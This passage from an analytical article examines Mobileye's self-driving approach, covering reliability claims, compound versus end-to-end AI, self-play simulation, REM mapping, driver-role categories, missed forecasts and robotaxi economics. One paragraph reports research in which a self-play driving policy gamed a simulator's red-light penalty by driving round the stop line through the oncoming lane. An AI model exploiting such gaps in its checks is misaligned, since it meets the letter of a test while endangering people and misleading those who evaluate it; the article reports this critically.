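The 2025 slides list a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 5 to 10 hours for Mobileye's own first-generation system, whereas Driving Vision News had attributed that range to Tesla's early approach. Mobileye expected 500 to 1,000 hours from the cameras alone in its next generation.

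The slide links this hundredfold gain to ten times the computing power and a "quadratic" improvement from redundancy. The PGF formula suggests a possible explanation, since two parts fail together a hundredth as often if each fails a tenth as often. But this assumes that ten times the computing power makes each part ten times more reliable, and the slide includes no evidence for this.

The 2026 slides still give no measured figure. They describe the MTBF of eyes-on systems only as "already optimized" and schedule the second-generation software for April 2026. Even an MTBF of 1,000 hours would be a tenth of what the 2020 slides required of the camera system, if both count the same kind of failure. Two systems at that level would fail together once in a million hours if their failures were independent, but about once in 91,000 hours if 1% of their failures were correlated.

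### The case for compound AI

A compound AI system consists of separately designed or trained parts, such as perception networks, RSS and PGF, whereas an end-to-end system uses a single network. In late 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz gave three arguments against end-to-end networks, in addition to their objection that these networks copy bad human driving.

They argued first that learning from data can miss useful abstractions. Large language models of the time struggled to multiply long numbers, but they could call a calculator. A car can similarly use a formula to calculate time to collision.

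Their next concern was rare events. Collecting examples will help quickly if a few kinds of unusual event cause most failures, but if there are thousands of kinds, each fix barely changes the failure rate. They pointed to public data on Tesla's system as evidence of slow progress, but the data covered one recent software version, and the audience heard it from a competitor.

The third argument is a theorem about training sensors together. In the toy model, radar and lidar each give the right answer except with a small probability ε. The camera is just as reliable, but the network has to multiply three signals to read it. A jointly trained network soon learns to copy the easy sensors. It is then right nearly all the time, and only its rare mistakes provide a training signal for learning the camera. If learning the camera alone takes time T, the joint network remains stuck at an error of ε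 for about T/ε, which is a thousand times longer when ε is one in a thousand. Training each sensor separately and taking a majority vote soon reduces the error to the order of ε².

The theorem identifies a real risk in combining sensors, but developers could avoid it by training the camera part first. The theorem also does not apply to Tesla, the main end-to-end rival in the presentation, because Tesla uses only cameras.

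Mobileye's own 2026 slides give the best reason to train end to end. Training can use errors in the final command to correct perception, so the network learns to notice what matters for driving. Fixed interfaces hinder this learning. If the sensing state can't represent a ball rolling out between parked cars, the planner can't learn to expect a child behind it.

In the same slides, Mobileye objected that a photorealistic simulator would need too much computing power to produce a billion hours of training. Within months, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) argued that photorealism is unnecessary and introduced a fast simulator that draws simple images of boxes, lanes and traffic lights. *Pictura* (2026) takes a similar approach. An end-to-end network can therefore practise driving from images on a large scale and learn from rewards instead of copying people. It still has to learn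 elsewhere how to interpret real camera images, with their glare and dirt.

The two sides' approaches have also become more similar. Mobileye already had a less reliable back-up, an end-to-end network that outputs driving commands. In 2026 it proposed training the separate parts of its system together by reinforcement learning, much as developers train language models to use tools. It would keep the interfaces between them because RSS uses these to check the car's decisions.

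### Three versions of the driving policy

In 2018 a learned planner handled comfort and RSS checked safety. By 2022 Shashua was also presenting RSS as a way to save computing power. Searching through many possible futures takes a lot of computation, and the methods that take less depend on the car knowing how others will behave. RSS requires neither the search nor that knowledge, because it calculates what the car must do now to stay safe under any behaviour its rules define as reasonable.

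But the 2022 policy also used deep learning to estimate other drivers' intentions, and used those estimates to adjust what counted as reasonable under RSS. For example, it could give more room to a car that seemed about to merge. This makes driving more natural, but it means a learned guess can affect the assumptions behind the proof.

The 2026 design has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part, Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI), is a driving policy that learns through self-play, in which many copies drive among one another in a simulator without human examples. Mobileye says it can simulate a billion hours overnight, while a fleet collects between a thousand and a million real hours a day. The slow part is a vision-language model for unusual scenes. It sends the fast part instructions such as "yield" or "turn right" but doesn't steer. A formal safety layer based on RSS and PGF checks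 the result.

Mobileye assigns decisions that "don't affect safety" to the slow part, but one of its own examples contradicts this. In that example, a police officer is directing traffic, and the car ignores the traffic light based on the model's output. If the model misclassified a pedestrian's wave as an officer's signal, the car could enter a junction against a red light, and the safety layer would have to prevent a crash.

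Some independent evidence suggests that such a layer helps. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner in simulation with and without a rule-based fallback. The fallback reduced collisions by 95% but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%.

### What simulated hours can validate

Shashua illustrated self-play with 12 simulated cars crossing the same junction area, each with its own destination. After tens of hours of training, none arrived and there were six collisions. After 140,000 hours, all 12 arrived, with two collisions, and after 2.8 million hours, all 12 arrived without a collision. These results show that the policy learned, but they cover only one scenario. A policy that crashed in half of all such scenarios would have an even chance of completing one without a collision. The slides also stop at 2.8 million hours and give no collision rate for the full billion hours.

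More simulated training doesn't guarantee good driving. Mobileye's slides cite Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system from Apple that drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia. One of their policies trained for 630 simulated years, or about 5.5 million hours, roughly twice the training in Mobileye's last example. It scored between 18 and 30 on three standard driving tests where Gigaflow scored above 90. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, which may explain part of the gap.

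Their other policy exploited a gap in the simulator's penalty for crossing a stop line on red, because the line covered only the correct lane. In about 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car drove round the line through the oncoming lane. The policy also avoided every collision in 63 tests at junctions, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. That can work between two cars running the same policy, but a human driver would not expect it. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise names the difference from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads.

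Varied training data can also reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 10 maps collided in 46.6% of tests against simple rule-following traffic, compared with 7.6% for those trained on 50,000 maps. For policies trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut collisions from 34.6% to 22.4%.

Mobileye's design addresses some of these problems. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps, while Mobileye builds its scenarios from maps of real roads. Sisask and colleagues gave their cars perfect information about their surroundings, whereas Mobileye adds errors modelled on those of its own perception system. But this error model can reproduce only the errors Mobileye knows about, and according to the slides, moving from simulation to real roads "requires innovation".

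Mobileye also wants to use simulation as evidence of safety, by running a billion hours on a map of each new city before launching robotaxis there. These runs can reveal planning mistakes that a real fleet would take years to encounter, including ones that depend on a city's road layout. But Mobileye's researchers warned in 2017 that a simulator must reproduce how people react. If the simulated pedestrians never run after a bus, the car could pass all billion hours without facing that situation.

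## Maps, consumer cars and the record of forecasts

The city maps in Mobileye's simulator come from consumer cars. Mobileye announced its mapping method, Road Experience Management (REM), in 2015, and cars from BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen began sending data in 2018. In his 2021 address, Shashua said that AI could detect other road users almost as well as people can, but that it was "not realistic" to expect it to work out every lane, traffic light and right of way too, as Schultz recorded. He argued that self-driving cars therefore need maps as well as cameras, so that they can look up most of this information.

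### How REM builds a map

REM works in three steps:

1. **Harvesting.** A car's driver-assistance system picks out lanes, signs and other landmarks. The car sends them to Mobileye in packets of about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, which contain no images.
2. **Map creation.** Servers align the drives of hundreds or thousands of cars along the same road and merge them. One car may misjudge its position or miss a sign behind a lorry, but the others fill the gaps.
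3. **Localisation.** A car using the map matches the landmarks it can see to those on the map, and so works out where it is.

The small packets keep this affordable. A car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year sends about 150 megabytes.

Other companies built high-definition maps using special vehicles with lidar and cameras. Shashua objected that such maps are more precise than a car needs, yet lack *semantics*, meaning what the road layout requires of a driver. His alternative, which he called an "AV map", is accurate to centimetres only locally, because a car has to know its distance from the kerb, and an error in the car's latitude does no harm if the kerb has the same error. The map has five layers of semantics: the paths that cars can take, priority between lanes, which lights and crossings apply to which lane, where to stop or yield, and how fast people usually drive.

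These layers are the hardest part of a map to automate, and REM derives them from how people drive. If drivers in the left lane wait at one light and ignore another, the first light applies to that lane. In another example, which Shashua gave in 2022, drivers had used their turn signal at one spot in 12 of 15 recorded drives, so a self-driving car using the map would signal there too. Fifteen drives is a small sample, but if each driver had a 50% chance of signalling, 12 or more would do so less than 2% of the time.

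A map that inferred rules only from drivers' behaviour would pick up their bad habits too, a weakness Shashua later criticised in end-to-end networks. REM partly avoids this by also recording the rules themselves. Its maps hold each lane's legal speed limit alongside the common speed, and they mark stop lines even where few drivers stop fully. The driving policy still has to choose between rule and habit when they conflict.

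### Driving without the map

By January 2022, Mobileye could generate a map of 2.5 million kilometres of European roads in less than a week, with no manual work. In 2025 it put its coverage at over 95% of roads in the United States and the European Union. Keeping the maps current is harder. Mobileye updated them monthly in 2021 and hoped to cut the interval to minutes, but even that would not help the first car to reach new roadworks.

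In its 2024 slides, Mobileye makes a narrower case for maps, as an aid to perception. Cameras are poor at judging the sideways position of distant objects. At 200 metres, an error of one degree shifts a car's estimated position by about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane, so the system may place a stopped car in the next lane when it is straight ahead. A map showing how the road bends helps correct this error and locate partly hidden vehicles.

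A year later, Mobileye presented RoadX, a network that finds lanes and road edges by combining a top-down camera view with the REM map. According to the slides, the map is an input "if available", and RoadX can work without it. In the 2026 self-play examples, the simulated cars drove "entirely map-blind", although Mobileye still feeds a map into the real car's system.

So a task that Shashua considered unrealistic without a map in 2021 had become possible four years later. The map is still useful because it shows junctions before the car's cameras can detect them, though being able to drive without it better protects the car when the map is out of date. Mobileye would have to publish its system's MTBF with and without the map to settle how much it helps, but none of its slides give that comparison. Mobileye also has a commercial reason to favour maps, since it sells REM licences per vehicle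 per year. Programmes it won in 2023 alone were expected to need more than 46.5 million of these licences.

### Robotaxis and cars that people own

Continent-wide maps matter most for privately owned cars. A robotaxi company can keep its fleet within one city and spread the cost of expensive equipment over fares earned all day, but a private owner wants to drive to other cities and has to pay for the equipment in the price of the car.

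Shashua built his 2022 address around the contrast between robotaxis and consumer AVs. His slides describe the robotaxi as *geofenced*, meaning confined to a mapped area, and costing tens of thousands of dollars. The consumer AV would drive everywhere, and its self-driving parts would cost less than $5,000. He called geography and cost the "weak spots" of robotaxi companies, naming Waymo, Argo, Cruise and Aurora. Mobileye would pursue both markets and use what it learned from robotaxis to prepare for consumer cars.

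A year later he was less enthusiastic about robotaxis. Globes' *Autonomous vehicles still on the radar* reported him saying that the difficulty was no longer the technology but building a business that didn't lose money. He added that Mobileye did not intend to provide transport services itself, but would supply the companies that did.

### The person in the driver's seat

A robotaxi passenger has no duties, but the owner of a partly autonomous car needs to know when to watch the road. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2023), in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that the SAE levels don't make this clear to buyers. They proposed four categories instead:

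| Category | What the person does | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on, hands-on | Drives | Watches the driver and intervenes in emergencies |
| Eyes-on, hands-off | Supervises the car | Drives, and checks that the driver is paying attention |
| Eyes-off, hands-off | May do other things, but stays in the seat | Drives within its ODD, and stops on the shoulder if nobody takes over |
| No driver | Nothing; a remote operator helps if the car gets stuck | Drives and stops safely |

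Their main technical complaint was that Level 3 allows a car to stop in its lane if the driver fails to take over. They considered that unsafe and wanted every eyes-off car to be able to reach the shoulder, which would remove most of the difference between Levels 3 and 4.

One worry about the second category is that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz replied that a camera watching drivers can keep them alert, and that people get distracted on easy roads in good weather, whereas the system struggles in bad weather and difficult traffic. This is plausible, but the problem grows as the system improves. Mobileye hoped its next cameras would average 1,000 hours between failures. At that rate, someone driving an hour a day would go nearly three years between failures and get almost no practice at stepping in.

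In eyes-off cars, the danger lies in handing control back to the driver. Some early Level 3 systems worked only on motorways at up to 40 miles an hour, so the driver had to take over whenever the traffic sped up. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz set their minimum at motorways up to 80 miles an hour, including the slip roads, so that a typical commute would involve one handover. They also wanted the car to be capable of more than it normally does, so that even a system that never changes lanes for convenience could swerve to avoid a dangerous cut-in. This approach suits motorways with a shoulder, but tunnels and roadworks may not have one.

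On stage, Shashua said of eyes-off driving, "You can go to sleep," as quoted in EEFocus' *重读Mobileye在CES上的演讲* (2023), a critical Chinese commentary on the talk. His written version, published a month later, contradicts this. It requires a qualified driver in the seat to sort out problems once the car has stopped, such as a police officer directing traffic, and a sleeping driver can't do that. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Mobileye said drivers could sleep only with "minds-off" systems, planned for 2029 and beyond.

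EEFocus also criticised Shashua for ignoring liability and "mode confusion", where people are unsure whether they are driving or supervising. It noted that the United Nations rule allowed automated lane-keeping systems at up to 130 kilometres an hour, but only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. Mobileye's first eyes-off product would fit that rule, but the urban and rural versions in the talk would not.

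When asked about liability, Mobileye said that it was working on the matter with its customers and that highly automated cars would need "new approaches to liability". It didn't say who should pay after a crash. The new vocabulary clears up much of the mode confusion, because an owner can understand "eyes-off" without reading a standard. But if the car is supposed to be responsible while the owner reads a book, a buyer needs to know whether the carmaker, Mobileye or an insurer is liable.

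### What carmakers can change

In his 2024 address, Shashua made that question harder by offering carmakers more control over how the car drives. Carmakers want their cars to feel different from their rivals', but writing a complete driving system is slow and risky. Mobileye rejects two compromises in its slides. In the first, the carmaker buys only the sensing and writes its own driving policy, but sensing is never perfect, and the policy has to allow for its particular faults. In the second, Mobileye writes the policy and lets the carmaker adjust settings, but these soon multiply. Covering three regions, day and night, and wet and dry roads already takes 12 versions of every setting.

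Mobileye's answer was the Driving Experience Platform (DXP), which separates the functions every car needs from the driving behaviour each brand can choose. Mobileye supplies the description of the road, an estimate of what other road users intend and the tools for calculating a path, and the carmaker writes the code for its chosen behaviour. At a roundabout, for example, Mobileye's software recognises the situation, and the carmaker's code determines whether the car yields and how firmly it brakes.

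This is a sensible division of labour, but some of the choices affect safety. In the slides, the carmaker can set the following distance and decide when to overtake, so two cars with identical sensors could carry different risks. RSS can set a minimum distance for both, but after a crash investigators would still have to establish whose code produced the decision.

### Safety against availability

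In 2025 Shashua compared companies on a chart of precision against recall. In machine learning, precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. Shashua used the terms more loosely, with precision meaning safety, measured by MTBF, and recall meaning availability, which combines the ODD, the ease of moving to new places and cost.

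Shashua placed Waymo high on precision and low on recall, and Tesla the other way round, with a question mark beside each. Mobileye planned to move from SuperVision, its supervised system, to Chauffeur, an eyes-off system for motorways due in 2027, and eventually to driving anywhere without supervision. Chauffeur would start with enough recall to be useful and then gain more, for example by adding radars around the car.

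Shashua chose the placements himself and did not base them on published measurements. The recall axis is especially hard to interpret, because halving a car's price moves it along the chart even if it can't drive on any more roads than before. The trade-off is real, but the chart gives Mobileye a flattering position between two rivals, and that position depends on a product it had not yet launched.

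### Forecasts and outcomes

Some of the dated forecasts in the addresses can be checked. Shashua made three of the forecasts below in January 2021. The others come from January 2022, when Mobileye (2022) and the Chinese carmaker Zeekr announced what they expected to be the world's first Level 4 car for private buyers.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Driverless ride service in Jerusalem in 2022 | Missed. In October 2026 Mobileye was still working towards driving without a safety driver |
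| A billion kilometres of road data a day in 2024 | About 100 to 130 million |
| Self-driving ready for consumer cars in 2025 | Missed. Eyes-off motorway driving is due in 2027 |
| Zeekr's Level 4 consumer car in 2024 | Missed. Mobileye's January 2024 slides list Zeekr only with the eyes-on SuperVision |
| EyeQ Ultra, one chip to run a whole self-driving car, in volume production in 2025 | Absent from the 2024 chip roadmap, which ends with the less powerful EyeQ7H |

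The second row gives a range because Mobileye's 2025 slides are inconsistent. They list a daily average of 62.4 million miles (100 million kilometres) for 2024, but the year's total of 29.6 billion miles works out at about 130 million kilometres a day. Even the higher figure is only about an eighth of the forecast. The daily distance still grew greatly, from about 8 million kilometres at the start of 2021, and gave REM enough data to cover most American and European roads. Shashua's forecast was much closer on how the data would be used than on how much there would be.

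The misses on self-driving are more serious because the planned system became more limited as its date slipped. In 2021 Shashua wanted buyers to be able to sit in the back seat by 2025 while the car drove itself everywhere. By January 2023 he expected an eyes-off system close to 2026, and by January 2025 the date had slipped to 2027. That system will drive only on motorways, with someone in the driver's seat.

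Shashua's forecasts for supervised driving have been more accurate. In January 2021 he promised SuperVision with Zeekr's parent company, Geely, by the end of that year, and the 2022 slides list Zeekr's 11-camera system among Mobileye's achievements for 2021. But SuperVision's sales are small. Mobileye expected to ship slightly under 60,000 of the systems in 2026, compared with about 39 million of its chips, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026).

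The misses may stem partly from Shashua's belief that driver assistance and autonomy are the same work. In 2023 he and Shalev-Shwartz wrote that SuperVision had done "all the heavy lifting" and that only adding redundant sensors remained. If so, eyes-off cars should have followed quickly. Carmakers seem less convinced. Shashua told investors in July 2026 that some were waiting to see a complete system work at scale and were meanwhile trying combinations of suppliers. Stellantis had chosen Mobileye for hands-free motorway driving in its high-volume cars but gave a later, riskier programme to others.

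### The promises of January 2026

Mobileye's most immediate promise at CES 2026 was that the ID. Buzz, Volkswagen's electric van, would drive without a safety driver in the United States by the fourth quarter of 2026. Commercial service would follow in 2027, first in Los Angeles with Uber, then in Oslo and Hamburg. In its slides, Mobileye also promised 100,000 robotaxis on the road by 2033, a target it later attributed to Volkswagen's self-driving division. That division also planned services in six cities by the end of 2027. The test fleet had just over 100 vehicles in January, so it would have to grow almost a thousandfold in seven years to reach the 2033 target.

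By autumn the project had advanced but still used safety drivers. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026) reported public rides with safety drivers in Hamburg, tests on a closed track in Orlando and approval for public deployment in Norway. On 29 October, two months before the deadline, Shashua described driver-out performance as "remaining a critical milestone", according to Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026).

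Shashua reversed his position on running a taxi service. In June, Mobileye (2026) announced that it would launch its own in an American city in 2027, with about 100 vehicles at first and about 17,000 over the following five years. Popa (2026) pointed out in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that Mobileye would then compete with some of its customers. Shashua called the service an extension of Mobileye's partnerships with those customers and said it would give the company direct operating experience.

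He told investors that the economics had become clearer since he ruled the idea out. He estimated that each robotaxi would bring in $125,000 a year, cost less than $100,000 to buy and cost "a few tens of thousands" to run. With running costs of $40,000 a year, a vehicle would recover its purchase price in about 14 months. The full fleet would cost up to $1.7 billion, which Mobileye could largely cover from its reserves and the $350 million a year it expects to generate. These estimates assume that nobody sits behind the wheel. A taxi that runs day and night would need several safety drivers working in shifts, and their wages could take up most of the margin.

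In January, Shashua also announced the purchase of Mentee Robotics for $900 million, $612 million of it in cash. He argued that humanoid robots and self-driving cars both need to be able to interpret what they see, follow instructions and learn in simulation. The plan is to test the robots at customers' sites in 2026, sell them to industry in 2028 and bring them into homes in 2030.

The deal was worth $341 million to Shashua, Mentee's largest shareholder, and $118 million to Shalev-Shwartz. Asked about the conflict of interest, Shashua told Globes in *Autonomous cars and robots have great synergy* that he "was not in the picture" and that Mobileye's board and Intel had approved the purchase without him. His answer addresses who made the decision but doesn't show that $900 million was a fair price for a company that had raised little more than $40 million and had no robots on sale. The purchase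 closed in early February.
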